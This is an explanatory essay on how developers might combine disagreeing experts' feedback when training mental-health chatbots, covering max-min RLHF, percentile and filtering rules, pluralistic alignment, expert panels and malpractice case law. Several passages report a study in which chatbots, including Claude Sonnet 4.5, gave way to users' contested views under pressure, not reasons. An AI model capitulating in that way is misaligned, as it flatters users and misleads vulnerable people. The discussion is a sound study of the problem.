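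In the psychiatrists' study, Rater C gave nearly every answer a 2 on boundaries. Max-min on that criterion would therefore have scored nearly all of them at 2 or below, leaving little basis in training for preferring one answer to another.

The obvious fix is to subtract each expert's average from her scores before comparing them. In the example, R3 and R4 then tie, because the lowest score for each is 0.875 points below that expert's average. But subtracting the average also makes an expert's score for one reply depend on which other replies she graded, and it removes any objection that applies to every reply, such as Rater C's to missing disclaimers.

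A developer could instead measure how much each expert gains or loses relative to a reference reply, such as the one the assistant gives now. But max-min then picks whichever of the four replies is the reference, because switching to any other makes at least one expert worse off. If the reference is the current reply, the assistant keeps giving it.

A better option may be to ask each expert which replies she would accept, as in the Malaysian study of multiple acceptable answers, and choose the reply with the highest mean score among those that all the experts accept. If the three experts accept anything they score at 5 or above, R3 and R4 remain and R3 wins. Each expert sets her threshold on her own scale, so a strict grader has no advantage as long as she sets it honestly. But she can still reject every reply, so the developer needs another rule for when no reply is acceptable to all.

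If an expert scores every reply lower by the same amount, all the means fall equally and their ranking stays the same. But the ranking can change if experts differ in how much of the scale they use. If the culturally informed expert kept her ranking but halved every score's distance from 5.5, R2 would have the highest mean, even though it loses to every other reply in head-to-head majority votes.

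### Training for the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known use of max-min in this field. The method first groups annotators by assigning each one to the reward model that best explains their choices, refitting the models, and repeating both steps until the groups stop changing. It then trains the language model. At each step, it finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the language model towards that group's preferences, with the usual penalty for moving away from the original model.

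GPT-4 simulated the annotators, using prompts that described two conflicting preferences at a time. The table shows how often GPT-4 also rated the trained model's answers above those of the untrained model, Tulu2-7B. Group A is the larger group in the 10:1 row.

| Training | Pair 1, A | Pair 1, B | Pair 2, A | Pair 2, B | Pair 3, A | Pair 3, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.5% | 60.0% | 54.5% | 56.0% | 57.8% | 55.6% |
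| One reward, groups 1:1 | 56.0% | 52.0% | 53.7% | 54.0% | 55.9% | 52.6% |
| One reward, groups 10:1 | 55.1% | 45.1% | 54.0% | 46.0% | 56.0% | 45.0% |

Training with a single reward on a 10:1 split left the smaller group worse off than no training. The evidence for max-min is weaker. Chakraborty and colleagues seem to have trained the max-min model on evenly split groups, so the fair comparison is the 1:1 row, where the gains range from about 1 to 8 points. All six differences favour max-min, but the test used only 50 prompts, so the standard error of a single win rate is around 7 points.

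Their objective also differs from the rule in the four-reply example. Leaving out the penalty, it is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{u}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(y)\big]$$

where π is the trained model's distribution over replies and r<sub>u</sub> is the reward for group u. This raises the lowest average, not the lowest score. In the example, the best policy gives R1 to 36 per cent of users, R2 to 50 per cent and R3 to 14 per cent. Every expert's average is then 5.93, which beats the 5.5 from always giving R4. But more than a third of the users receive a reply that the engagement-centred expert scored 2. The average looks fair because other users received replies she liked, which is no help to the person who got R1. To put a floor under each reply, the developer has to take the minimum for every reply before averaging, and that leads back to R4.

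### Small groups and arbitrary zeros

Max-min needs a good reward model for whichever group is worst off, but a small group provides little data to train one. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, tested this with simulated groups writing film reviews, where the majority wanted concise reviews and the minority wanted reviews that were both concise and positive. Max-min achieved a minority score of 0.673 when the minority supplied 20 per cent of the data, and 0.590 when it supplied 1 per cent. With perfect knowledge of both groups' preferences, the score would have been 0.808.

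Their own method learns a shared set of features from everyone's comparisons and learns only the weights on those features separately for each group. It reached 0.725 and 0.687 in the same two cases. On school maths problems, where the minority wanted elaborate explanations, it did much better than ordinary max-min at minority shares of up to 10 per cent but worse at 15 and 20 per cent (0.277 against 0.317, and 0.270 against 0.296). Sharing features therefore seems to help when a group has too little data of its own and to hurt once it has enough. By their analysis, how well ordinary max-min works for a group depends on the number of labels the group supplies, so a school of thought that makes up a third of a panel could still supply too few.

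Mukherjee and colleagues also state a lemma that the worst-off group is the one whose ideal policy, chosen for it alone, spreads probability most evenly over replies, which roughly means the group with the weakest preferences. This can't be true for every set of rewards, because subtracting 5 from all of one group's rewards can make it the worst off without changing its ideal policy.

The same objection applies to any max-min method that uses only comparisons. Comparisons don't determine the zero point of each group's reward, so which group counts as worst off depends on a constant that no expert supplied. The "acceptable" and "good" labels that anchored the spread of scores could also fix the zero point, provided the developer is willing to treat one school's "acceptable" as equal to another's.

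### Between the minimum and the mean

Developers need not choose either extreme. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, start from an existing family of rules with one setting, α:

$$A_\alpha(r_1,\dots,r_N)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{\alpha r_i}\right)$$

At α = 0 the rule becomes the mean, and as α falls towards minus infinity it approaches the minimum. In the four-reply example, R4 gets 5.5 at every α because its scores are equal. R3 gets 5.68 at α = −0.5 and 5.40 at α = −1, so the winner changes between those two values. Clinical practice provides no basis for choosing α, and the same α has a different effect on a 100-point scale.

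Srewa and colleagues replace α with weights that change during training. Each group has a running score between 0 and 1 for how well the model has served it, and a group whose score is 0.1 below another's gets about 2.7 times the other group's weight. Once the groups' rewards are nearly equal, the method goes back to the plain mean.

The tests of adaptive weights used language models with up to 3 billion parameters, which had to reproduce how different countries or American demographic groups answer survey questions. A separate model predicted each group's answers and supplied the rewards. Compared with the mean, adaptive weights improved the result for the worst-served group by up to 28 per cent. They also usually beat max-min on the average across groups, but on the American survey the smallest model averaged 0.823 with max-min and 0.780 with adaptive weights. When the 3-billion-parameter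 model had to rank the answers instead, max-min gave a slightly better result for the worst-served group (0.294 against 0.285) but a considerably lower average (0.434 against 0.499).

Compromise is easier on survey questions than in counselling, where a reply either refers a person in crisis to a hotline or doesn't. If 30 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of another choose a survey answer, a model that predicts 40 per cent is fairly close to both. In the international test, the best model scored 0.861 on average and 0.843 for the country where it did worst, so there was little conflict left to resolve.

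All these methods also require more resources than ordinary training. *MPO* (2025) points out that balancing competing rewards tends to make training unstable and that fitting several reward models takes a lot of compute.

### Judging a reply by its lower tail

A related rule uses a distributional reward model to rank replies by a low percentile of their predicted scores. Ranking by the bottom 1 per cent made the 2023 models of Siththaranjan and colleagues more resistant to jailbreaks. With a panel of experts, the choice of percentile determines how small a school of thought can be and still block a reply.

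Suppose engagement-centred clinicians make up 10 per cent of a large panel, the other two schools make up 45 per cent each, and everyone gives the scores in the four-reply table. At the 5th percentile, R1 gets the engagement-centred score of 2 and R4 wins. At the 20th percentile, the rule ignores that school's scores, so R1 gets a 6 and wins, although a tenth of the panel gave it a 2. The developer who chooses the percentile is therefore deciding how large a minority must be for its low scores to affect the result.

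Max-min is also sensitive to noise. Suppose all experts agree that a reply deserves a 6, but each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The lowest of three scores will average about 5.2, and the lowest of ten about 4.5, so max-min would penalise a reply for having more graders. Estimating a percentile from a fitted distribution avoids this problem, but a few graders per reply provide almost no information about the bottom 1 per cent, so the result depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution.

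### Leaving contested replies out

A developer can leave a disagreement unresolved and prevent the assistant from learning from it. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) did this in *Judging the Judges* when training a small language model on medical questions. Two AI judges scored every answer against written criteria. If their scores differed by more than 30 per cent of the scale, the method replaced the answer's reward with the average reward for the other answers to the same question, so that the answer did not affect the update.

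| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.257 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o mini alone | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, mean | 0.307 |
| The same, contested answers dropped | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| The same, contested answers dropped | 0.364 |

Liu and colleagues found that averaging two judges worked worse than using the better one alone, but averaging them and dropping the answers they disagreed on worked better than both. GPT-4o mini also graded the final test, but the best combination still came first when a model from another family regraded the answers.

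The effect of dropping answers depends on how many are dropped. In a test on 1,000 prompts with Gemini and DeepSeek, dropping about 5 per cent raised the score from 0.314 to 0.330, but dropping only 2 per cent lowered it to 0.273, and dropping 14 per cent lowered it to 0.251, below the untrained model's 0.266. Chance differences between training runs may explain part of this pattern, since it is hard to see why 2 per cent should hurt and 5 per cent help. Dropping answers also isn't enough on its own. When DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini gave plain ratings without confidence weights, the version with dropping scored 0.295, worse than either judge alone.

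AI judges that disagree about a medical answer have often made a mistake, which is a good reason to ignore the score. The method is much less suitable for professionals who disagree on principle. In the four-reply example, the scores for R1, R2 and R3 differ by 7, 5 and 4 points, all above the threshold of 3, so these replies receive R4's reward of 5.5 instead of their own. All four replies then have the same reward, so the assistant learns nothing from the question. If this happens whenever a user mentions suicide, training leaves the assistant's habits unchanged on the messages where experts disagree, and no expert has approved those habits. The filter that removed widely split items from HelpSteer3-Preference carries the same risk at an earlier stage.

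Liu and colleagues also acknowledge the danger that one judge may have correctly spotted a safety problem that the other missed. Dropping the answer discards that warning, which max-min would have used.

### Giving the user several answers

Every rule described so far selects one policy for everybody. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to avoid this. An Overton-pluralistic system presents all the reasonable answers to a question. (The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas a society finds acceptable at a given time.) A steerable system follows whichever perspective somebody specifies, and a distributional system gives each answer as often as a reference population would.

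Sorensen and colleagues recommend the Overton approach for advice because it encourages people to weigh several views instead of adopting the one the system states. They count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a substantial part of the population agrees with it, and they allow extra restrictions for safety. An earlier system for this approach needed several community-specific models and another model to summarise their outputs, while *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to cover the different perspectives.

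A list of reasonable views may be just what a good clinician would offer someone choosing between two treatments for back pain, but it is a strange reply to the user in the example, who may be suicidal. "Some clinicians would urge you to get help tonight, and others would first want to hear what happened" leaves that user to settle a professional dispute. The user might also take it to mean that experts doubt whether the danger is real, which is plausible but would take a study with users to confirm. Sorensen and colleagues name a related risk, false balance, in which the system presents a fringe view as equal to a well-supported one. They suggest stating how much support each view has, but that would do little to comfort this user.

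One reply can also combine the frameworks without mentioning them. It could reflect the feeling back, ask what has happened, ask directly about thoughts of suicide, and offer a crisis contact without insisting on it. That might satisfy all three experts better than the invented R4. Developers should look for such replies before they argue about decision rules, because experts may disagree about four sample replies even if their frameworks are compatible. But an expert who believes that the user may close the chat after one line will still care a lot about what the combined reply says first.

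### Following a named framework

A steerable system follows one framework at a time instead of mixing them. If the developer, the service or the user names the safety-first framework, the system gives R1, and if they name the engagement-centred one, it gives R2. It never gives R4, since no expert ranks that first. This benefits a crisis service because the assistant behaves consistently from one message to the next and an outsider can check its behaviour against a stated standard. Halpern and colleagues, whose ensembles contain several reward models, also suggest this approach for safety policies that differ between groups.

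To check that an assistant follows the safety-first framework, testers need cases such as R1 against R2, where the frameworks recommend different things. A test made up mostly of messages on which all the frameworks agree would reveal little about which one the assistant follows. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) found a similar problem when it examined whether language models follow a particular organisation's policy. In one domain, models could make similarly accurate final decisions while differing widely in how faithfully they applied the policy. Sorensen and colleagues also warn that a broadly defined perspective can turn into a stereotype of the people who hold it.

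A system that follows different perspectives for different users can also serve each group better than one that uses the same policy for everyone. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) define a learned policy's distortion for a group as the worst-case ratio between the average value achieved by the best fixed policy for that group and the average value achieved by the learned policy. Either policy may choose at random between replies. Comparisons alone may not be enough to determine these averages, so some distortion is unavoidable. Their algorithm needs only one comparison per user and learns one policy that takes the user's group as an input. In tests on people's coffee ratings and on ratings generated by a language model, it reduced distortion for every group they evaluated.

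Coffee drinkers, though, rate coffee they will drink themselves. In the crisis example, the user doesn't belong to any of the clinicians' schools, so the data can't show which school's reply this user should get. Choosing a framework based on the user's message would make the people who resist help most firmly the least likely to be offered it. In this case, the user's request not to be sent to a hotline would favour the engagement-centred framework.

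Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* that assistants trained on human feedback tend to adopt whatever view the user expresses. In a small test on contested questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, both since superseded, often moved towards the user's position and did poorly at revising their answers in response to reasons rather than pressure. This is a more general reason for caution about an assistant that takes its framework from the user's message, because nobody could tell from a single reply whether it was following a clinical policy or just giving way.

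### Matching the experts' shares

If each school makes up a third of the profession, a distributional system would give each of R1, R2 and R3 to a third of users. Halpern and colleagues suggest drawing one policy at random according to its weight, mainly for creative work, where variety is wanted. Sorensen and colleagues consider the approach useful for simulating a population's opinions. They note that it repeats answers in proportion to how common they are, even when they are harmful, and that randomness is undesirable where a system's behaviour has to be tightly controlled.

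If a crisis service chose its answers by random draw, two users could send the same message on the same evening and receive replies that differ in whether they mention emergency help. No one could explain the difference to them or their families. If the system draws again at every turn, one user might be urged to call a hotline, then asked gently about their day, then urged to call again. Drawing once per conversation would prevent these shifts but not the differences between users.

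Vishwarupe and colleagues rightly point out that a user sees one reply, not a distribution of replies. A system can represent every school perfectly across a million conversations while each user gets an answer based on only one. Patients already get whichever clinician is available, and with her a framework nobody chose, which might seem to justify choosing at random. But a clinician can notice that her approach is failing and change it, and she can answer for what she did.

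### Handing the case to a person

Referring contested cases to a human seems to avoid the need to choose between frameworks, and it may be the best option for some cases. A person can ask questions, follow up the next day and find out whether the user lives alone. Missing context probably causes some of the disagreement, so a clinician who gathers the facts may resolve part of it.

The system must identify which cases to refer. Predicted disagreement is a weak trigger because models have so far been poor at detecting contested items. It would be safer to refer by subject, for example every message that hints at suicide, whether or not the model predicts disagreement. A service that receives 10,000 messages a day and refers a fifth of them, roughly the rate at which HealthBench's physicians disagreed, would need enough staff to read 2,000 a day.

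The user also needs an answer while waiting, and the experts would have the same disagreement over that reply. "I'm connecting you with someone" is close to what the safety-first expert wanted. The engagement-centred expert would object that it does what this user explicitly asked the assistant not to do, and that it may end the conversation before anyone takes over. A service could ask for the user's consent first, but then it has to decide what to do if the user refuses.

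The person who takes over a contested case is not neutral either. If a service refers such cases to whoever is on duty and gives them no policy to follow, the framework the user gets depends on who is on shift.

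## Who decides which professional framework applies?

A service can choose a framework in advance so that the one a user gets doesn't depend on who is on duty, but somebody still has to make that choice. Jafari and colleagues suggest that deployment decisions might weight the frameworks differently depending on the use case. Stanford HAI states their advice more firmly, saying that developers should model each framework separately and use it where it is most appropriate. However, the psychiatrists already disagreed about what was appropriate.

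### "Most appropriate" by whose standard?

Suppose a developer has a reward model for each of the three frameworks and asks one clinician from each which framework the assistant should follow for four messages. These answers are invented but plausible:

| Message | Safety-first clinician | Engagement-centred clinician | Culturally informed clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I've just taken thirty tablets" | Safety-first | Safety-first | Safety-first |
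| "I keep skipping my therapy exercises" | Engagement-centred | Engagement-centred | Engagement-centred |
| "My family says depression is a lack of faith" | Culturally informed | Culturally informed | Culturally informed |
| "Nothing seems worth doing, and don't send me to a hotline" | Safety-first | Engagement-centred | Culturally informed |

For the last message, each clinician names her own framework. One thinks the possibility of suicide settles the matter, another thinks the user's refusal of a hotline does, and the third points out that nobody knows why the user refuses. Asking which framework is most appropriate here only repeats the original disagreement.

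The first message also gives little reason for separate models, because all three clinicians would probably write much the same reply. Separate models help most with messages like the third, where clinicians might write different replies but still agree on whose approach suits the user. The psychiatrists' study didn't measure how common such messages are. A developer could find out cheaply by asking experts, before they see any replies, which framework should apply to each message.

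### Can a rule be neutral between frameworks?

Drawing lots would favour none of the three frameworks, whatever the effect on users, but somebody would still have to decide how many frameworks to include. Voting requires more decisions, including which voting method to use. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should borrow from social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. In one of their examples, with 23 voters and three options, three established voting methods produce three different winners.

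They also describe Arrow's theorem, a result from the 1950s about combining individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking. Suppose the method must work for any set of rankings, respect every unanimous preference, and rank any two options using only people's preferences between those two. Arrow proved that the only methods that meet these conditions let one person dictate the result. Gârbacea takes this as a reason to think that no way of aggregating preferences is value-neutral, while granting that the theorem's conditions do not carry over directly to reward models. The example of the 23 voters is enough to support her conclusion, because the choice of voting method determines the winner.

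In constitutional AI, a language model judges answers against a list of principles called a constitution. Halpern and colleagues note that such a list is itself made by combining people's views, and that someone must use discretion when principles conflict. In the fourth message above, for example, "protect life" conflicts with "respect the user's wishes".

Vishwarupe and colleagues ran into the same regress when they tried to measure whether a chatbot changes its position for "principled" reasons, because people differ about what counts as a good reason. They suggest using judges with a range of standards, stating one standard openly, or matching the standards of the people who will use the system. With each option, somebody still has to choose the judges, the standard or the population, and the researchers say they have not resolved the question.

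Neutrality may be too much to ask for. People accept losing an election if they had a vote and can try again later. A clinician might also accept an assistant that follows a framework she rejects if she knows who chose it and can challenge the choice. It therefore matters what each possible decision-maker knows about the users, what they stand to gain, and whether anyone can overrule them.

### Developers, services and professional bodies

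Developers now choose by default, since they recruit the experts and decide how to combine the scores. Jafari and colleagues call averaging a policy choice because it determines which errors the system makes and who bears the clinical risk. Developers have the advantage of seeing far more conversations than any clinician does, but their interests favour particular frameworks. A company that earns more when people keep chatting has a reason to prefer the engagement-centred framework, and one that fears lawsuits has a reason to prefer the safety-first one. Even a developer who chose on purely clinical grounds would find it hard to convince anybody that it had done so.

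A crisis line, clinic or university counselling service is better placed to choose a framework. It has a stated purpose, knows roughly who its users are, and usually answers to a board or regulator. A youth helpline that promises not to contact anyone without consent could reasonably adopt the engagement-centred framework and say so on its website. Conitzer and colleagues consider building several AI systems on similar grounds, comparing this to diners who split up because they can't agree on a restaurant, but warn that doing so could divide people unnecessarily.

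Even a well-informed service will help some users at the expense of others. Jafari and colleagues point out that people with little access to professional care may lose the most if a safety-first assistant ends a supportive conversation by referring them elsewhere. People in acute danger may be worst off without that referral. Many people in distress write to a general-purpose chatbot that no clinical service has deployed, so the choice of framework falls to the developer.

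Professional bodies could issue guidelines for these chatbots. Existing guidelines on assessing risk are meant for clinicians who look after a patient over time, and Jafari and colleagues say they don't translate directly to grading a single reply. The experts writing new guidelines would have to settle their differences by discussion, majority or compromise, so the result would still be a consensus label, only longer. Unlike a reward model, it would at least come with reasons and named authors.

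Professions also have their own interests. LSU Law's *Schools of Practice*, a short history of expert testimony in American malpractice cases, describes physicians who didn't want to testify against colleagues but readily called homeopaths incompetent. Psychiatrists, psychologists and social workers might each produce a different guideline for chatbots, and a developer would then have to choose a profession before choosing a framework.

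### Leaving the choice to the user

Gârbacea makes the strongest case for letting users decide. She argues that an aggregated reward model serves an average user who may not exist, whereas a personalised one can serve people with minority preferences better without making the majority worse off. She reports that personalised models beat ordinary ones by 15 to 30 per cent on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised text generation. This is good evidence that models can adapt to people's tastes, but little evidence of whether somebody in crisis benefits from the reply they prefer.

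In several of the conditions the psychiatrists graded, a user's preference may be part of the illness. An anxious user may want permission to avoid a party, and a user with obsessive-compulsive disorder may want repeated reassurance that the door is locked. An assistant that learned these preferences would please both users but might worsen their conditions. A suicidal user's wish to be left alone can be a symptom or a sensible response to a bad experience with a hotline, and an assistant can't tell which from one message.

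Gârbacea would limit personalisation. Users could set matters such as tone, length and format, but safeguards would be required for vulnerable people and emotionally charged situations, and safety-critical information would be the same for everyone. This works well for most requests, but the experts disagree about where a crisis number belongs. A safety-first clinician would call it safety-critical information, which the assistant must always give, while an engagement-centred clinician might treat when to offer it as a matter of tone and timing. Gârbacea wants people to set such boundaries through open deliberation, which again raises the question of who takes part.

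Another worry is that an assistant that adapts to users may learn to agree with them. In the small test of two chatbots by Vishwarupe and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's view in 73 per cent of 198 conversations. Coders judged 18 per cent of its revisions to be principled and 49 per cent to be capitulations. In every conversation, the user insisted on a contested view without offering new evidence, so the study can't show how much the model would have shifted after a neutral message.

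The coding rules also made the models look worse, since coders had to choose "capitulation" whenever the reason for a revision was unclear. This rule would make the figure for principled revisions a lower bound, although Vishwarupe and colleagues describe it as an upper bound. Even so, the models gave way most readily on interpersonal and professional questions where, as in much of counselling, there was no fact to check.

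Asking users in advance is one way to respect them without relying on choices made in crisis. Some psychiatric patients already write advance directives, which state how they want clinicians to treat them if they become too ill to decide. A chatbot could similarly ask a user on an ordinary day what it should do if they ever seem suicidal, and whether it should follow that answer even if they later object. Gârbacea's point that people have preferences about their preferences supports this. Most users would probably skip the question, though, so somebody would have to set the default for them.

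### A panel of professionals and patients

Conitzer and colleagues start by asking how to represent the people an AI system will affect. Developers could select a panel that mirrors the wider population, as citizens' assemblies do, or let stakeholders elect representatives or delegate their votes. The panel members could then rank sample replies, and developers would combine the rankings using an explicit, published rule before training. Or developers could simulate a representative panel for every new reply, much as jury learning does.

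For mental health, such a panel would include more than psychiatrists. Jafari and colleagues mention patients, carers, peer support specialists and community health workers, and expect that including them would increase disagreement. More disagreement doesn't count against a panel whose purpose is to decide legitimately, but the panel can't rely on its members agreeing.

It would also be hard to represent the people with most at stake. Former patients can describe which replies helped them, but those who closed the chat and never sought help again are difficult to recruit, and those who died cannot take part. A panel of survivors might therefore overrate whatever approach kept them talking. Conitzer and colleagues suggest dedicated representatives for stakeholders who cannot speak for themselves, such as small children. Bereaved families might take that role, although they would have strong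 views of their own.

Most democratic voting rules give every voter the same weight. Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether this should apply to AI feedback, where some evaluators have more experience than others. If 50 patients and 10 psychiatrists vote as two blocs and every vote counts equally, the patients always win. The blocs tie if each psychiatrist gets five votes, and the psychiatrists always win if each gets six, but no clinical finding could show which weight is correct.

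Panel members may also exaggerate to pull an average towards their own view. Conitzer and colleagues point out that taking the median removes this incentive. If one evaluator thinks a reply deserves a 3 and two others give it a 6, the median stays at 6 whether she reports a 3 or a 0. But with three scores, hers has no effect whenever the other two agree, however serious her objection.

A panel could avoid part of the argument over weights by separating predictions from priorities. Professionals would estimate the likely effects of each reply, such as how many users would call a hotline and how many would leave. The whole panel would then decide how to trade these outcomes against each other. Conitzer and colleagues cite research suggesting that votes by diverse groups tend to be accurate on questions of fact, but priorities have no factual answer. The separation is imperfect, since psychiatrists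 are poor at predicting suicide and their predictions may reflect their frameworks. Even so, clinicians' qualifications would not give them authority over how much risk other people should accept.

### How courts treat a divided profession

English courts have long had to decide what to do when respectable doctors disagree, and the leading case came from psychiatry. John Bolam, a voluntary patient at Friern Hospital, had electroconvulsive therapy, in which doctors set off a seizure with an electric current. They gave him no muscle relaxant and did not restrain him, and he suffered serious fractures. Psychiatrists disagreed about relaxants at the time, partly because the drugs carried their own risks. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), the judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts, even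 if others reject it. The jury found for the hospital.

The House of Lords later held, in *Maynard* (1984), that a judge cannot find a doctor negligent merely because the judge prefers one respectable body of opinion to another. *Bolitho* (1997) limited this rule. A court may reject an expert opinion that does not withstand logical analysis, for example because it ignores the balance of risks and benefits, though the Lords expected this to happen rarely. The case concerned a two-year-old boy with breathing difficulties who suffered brain damage after a doctor failed to attend. Experts disagreed about whether a competent doctor would have put a tube into his airway beforehand, and the boy's family lost.

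Many American states have a similar defence, the two-schools-of-thought doctrine. In the Pennsylvania Supreme Court's *Jones v. Chidester* (1992), a patient sued over a surgeon's use of a tourniquet. The trial judge told the jury that a "reputable and respected" body of experts was enough to protect the surgeon, but the Supreme Court required the support of a "considerable number" of them. Schachtman Law's *Two Schools of Thought for Warning Standards* notes that the court let the jury decide how many that was. According to *Panacea or Pandora's Box*, a law review article, American courts have used three tests for what makes a school: how many supporters it has, whether a respectable minority supports it, and what a reasonable and prudent doctor would do.

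A minority of experts can form a school of thought. In *Gala v. Hamilton*, which the Pennsylvania Supreme Court decided in 1998, the trial judge had told jurors to accept a procedure that a considerable number of respected experts recognised, even if most doctors did not. But under one of the Supreme Court's opinions in the case, one person's beliefs do not make a school if nobody else has adopted them. By that standard, the three psychiatrists' scores would not establish three schools, because only one person represented each framework.

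Some consensus labels are stricter than these legal tests. A majority vote will label a reply unsafe if most clinicians on the panel reject it, even though a clinician who wrote the same reply in line with a responsible minority would not be negligent. *Bolam* also does not protect a reply halfway between two schools of thought if neither school would accept it.

Different rules govern what a doctor must tell a patient. In *Sidaway* (1985), a surgeon had not explained a less than 1 per cent risk of paralysis, and the House of Lords left such decisions largely to medical opinion. The UK Supreme Court departed from this in *Montgomery* (2015). Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes, and her obstetrician did not tell her that her baby's shoulders might get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her son was born with severe disabilities. The court held that doctors must take reasonable care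 to make patients aware of the risks that matter to them and of reasonable alternative treatments. It allowed an exception where telling patients would seriously damage their health.

However, in *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the same court held that doctors, not patients, decide which alternative treatments are reasonable, using their professional judgement subject to the *Bolam* test. Under English law, therefore, professionals identify the acceptable options, courts can reject bad reasoning, and the patient chooses. Something similar could work for chatbots if a service told users at sign-up which framework its assistant follows and how other services differ. Sign-up is a better time to explain this than after a user has written that nothing seems worth doing.

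None of these rulings concerns AI, and the proposals by Jafari, Conitzer and Gârbacea do not draw on them, so this comparison is only an analogy. The rulings determine when a doctor must pay for past harm, whereas training determines what an assistant will do next. Under *Bolam*, a court can permit two practices without choosing between them, but a developer with one assistant has to choose.

A widely used assistant's choice of framework also affects far more people than a single doctor's. When doctors follow different schools, a mistaken school harms only the patients of doctors who follow it, and the profession can compare the results. If one widely used assistant adopts the mistaken school, nearly all its users receive the same bad advice, and there may be nothing to compare it with. This is a good reason for different services to adopt different frameworks, even if each framework seems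 equally reasonable today.

### When a minority is simply wrong

An obvious objection to preserving expert disagreement is that some experts are wrong. A reward head trained on a discredited school would reproduce its advice as faithfully as any other, and calling the school a "framework" would make it look respectable. Nina Vasan, who co-wrote the psychiatrists' study, told Stanford HAI that the experts were each right in their own way and applied equally valid rubrics. The study can't show this, because it measured whether the experts agreed, not whether their advice helped anyone. If one psychiatrist thinks a cold reply drives users away and another thinks it makes no difference, at least one of them is mistaken.

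The history of ECT supports the objection. The jury in 1957 may have been right not to hold the hospital liable for giving ECT without muscle relaxants, since respected psychiatrists did the same. But relaxants later became routine, and an assistant trained that year to follow those psychiatrists would have gone on recommending treatment without them.

This is a stronger argument against deploying every framework than against recording them all. A developer can keep dissenting experts' scores and give them no weight in training. If the dissenters turn out to be right, the developer can retrain the model with their scores, whereas a developer who kept only averages would have to pay for new labels.

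To decide which schools to deploy, a developer needs a way to tell a respectable minority from a mistaken one. Counting supporters is a poor test, because better practices also start out with few. Following *Bolitho*, the developer could ask whether a school can explain how it weighed the risks of its approach against the benefits. In a later English case, *Shakoor v Situ* (2000), a patient died after taking a Chinese herbal remedy. The judge held the herbalist to the standards of his own art, but also expected him to take account of warnings in orthodox medical journals. A school of psychiatry should likewise have to respond to evidence from outside it.

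The most useful question to ask about a framework may be what evidence would change its supporters' minds. An engagement-centred clinician who believes that giving a hotline number drives users away could say how many would have to stay before she gave up the claim. If the evidence went against her and she kept the claim, a developer would have good reason to stop using that part of her framework. She could still think that a user's trust is worth some extra risk, since that is a judgement about priorities.

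### Prohibitions that every school accepts

Some replies are unacceptable under any of the three frameworks, such as one that encourages suicide or states a lethal dose. A developer could ask each school for its prohibitions and enforce those that all three accept, without choosing between frameworks. The psychiatrists' study gives little indication of how long that list would be, because on average its raters found little potential for harm in the replies. Experts might agree much more on plainly dangerous replies than they did on these.

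The list of prohibitions should stay short. If each one needs unanimous support, any school can veto it, so nobody can turn a disputed preference into a universal rule. Psychiatrist C might want to forbid any reply that doesn't state that it comes from an AI, but Psychiatrist A could object. Reese and colleagues' rules for users with psychosis would probably not get unanimous support either, since they forbid encouraging the user to go on talking.

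Prohibitions rule out some replies, but they don't determine which of the remaining ones to give the user who refuses a hotline. They do make a wrong choice of framework less dangerous, which is a reason to agree on them first.

### Letting outcomes decide

A service could compare frameworks by randomly assigning users to assistants that follow different ones and measuring how the users fare, rather than asking experts which framework is best. But somebody has to choose which outcome to measure. A safety-first clinician might count calls to a crisis line, while an engagement-centred one might count users who return the next day, and each framework could score higher on the measure its own supporters chose.

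Both clinicians would accept deaths by suicide as an outcome, but deaths are too rare for most trials. A trial would need about 3,800 users in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 12 per cent in the share who contact a crisis service, at the usual significance level. It would need about 470,000 in each group to detect a fall in suicides from one in 10,000 users to half that rate during the follow-up. A large developer might have enough users, but it would need to find out, with their consent, what happened to them outside the chat, and have staff ready to intervene.

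Smaller trials could still help if they measured the outcomes each school cares about. If one assistant led to more crisis calls and kept more users in the conversation, clinicians from both schools would have a reason to prefer it. If it improved one outcome and worsened the other, the trial would measure the trade-off, and the service or panel would have to decide whether to accept it.

### What developers disclose

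Outsiders can't challenge a choice of framework if they don't know anyone made it. Jafari and colleagues ask developers to report how reliably their experts agree, document which perspectives informed a system, and acknowledge the alternatives. They cite a review that found most major papers on RLHF gave no agreement statistics in their methods sections.

The 71 to 77 per cent agreement reported for OpenAI's 2025 panel of mental health experts is not enough to show whether they agreed moderately or very little after correcting for chance. With yes-or-no grades and 74 per cent agreement, kappa, which makes this correction, would be 0.48 if the experts approved half of the answers but 0.19 if they approved 80 per cent. The percentage also doesn't show which frameworks the experts used or what happened when those frameworks conflicted.

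HealthBench, which OpenAI also released in 2025, is more informative because it includes individual physicians' judgements. Borgohain and Mariathas used these to measure the disagreement, although they had to guess the physicians' specialties. A developer could add each expert's training and school under an anonymous identifier, as long as the panel was large enough that readers couldn't identify individual experts.

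Outsiders would learn less from a framework's name than from examples. Jafari and colleagues say that personal experience partly shapes an expert's framework, so two clinicians could both call themselves safety-first and answer the same user differently. A developer could instead publish a few dozen messages that its experts disagreed about how to answer. For each one, it could include the reply it wants the assistant to give, the objections to that reply, and the name of whoever made the final decision.
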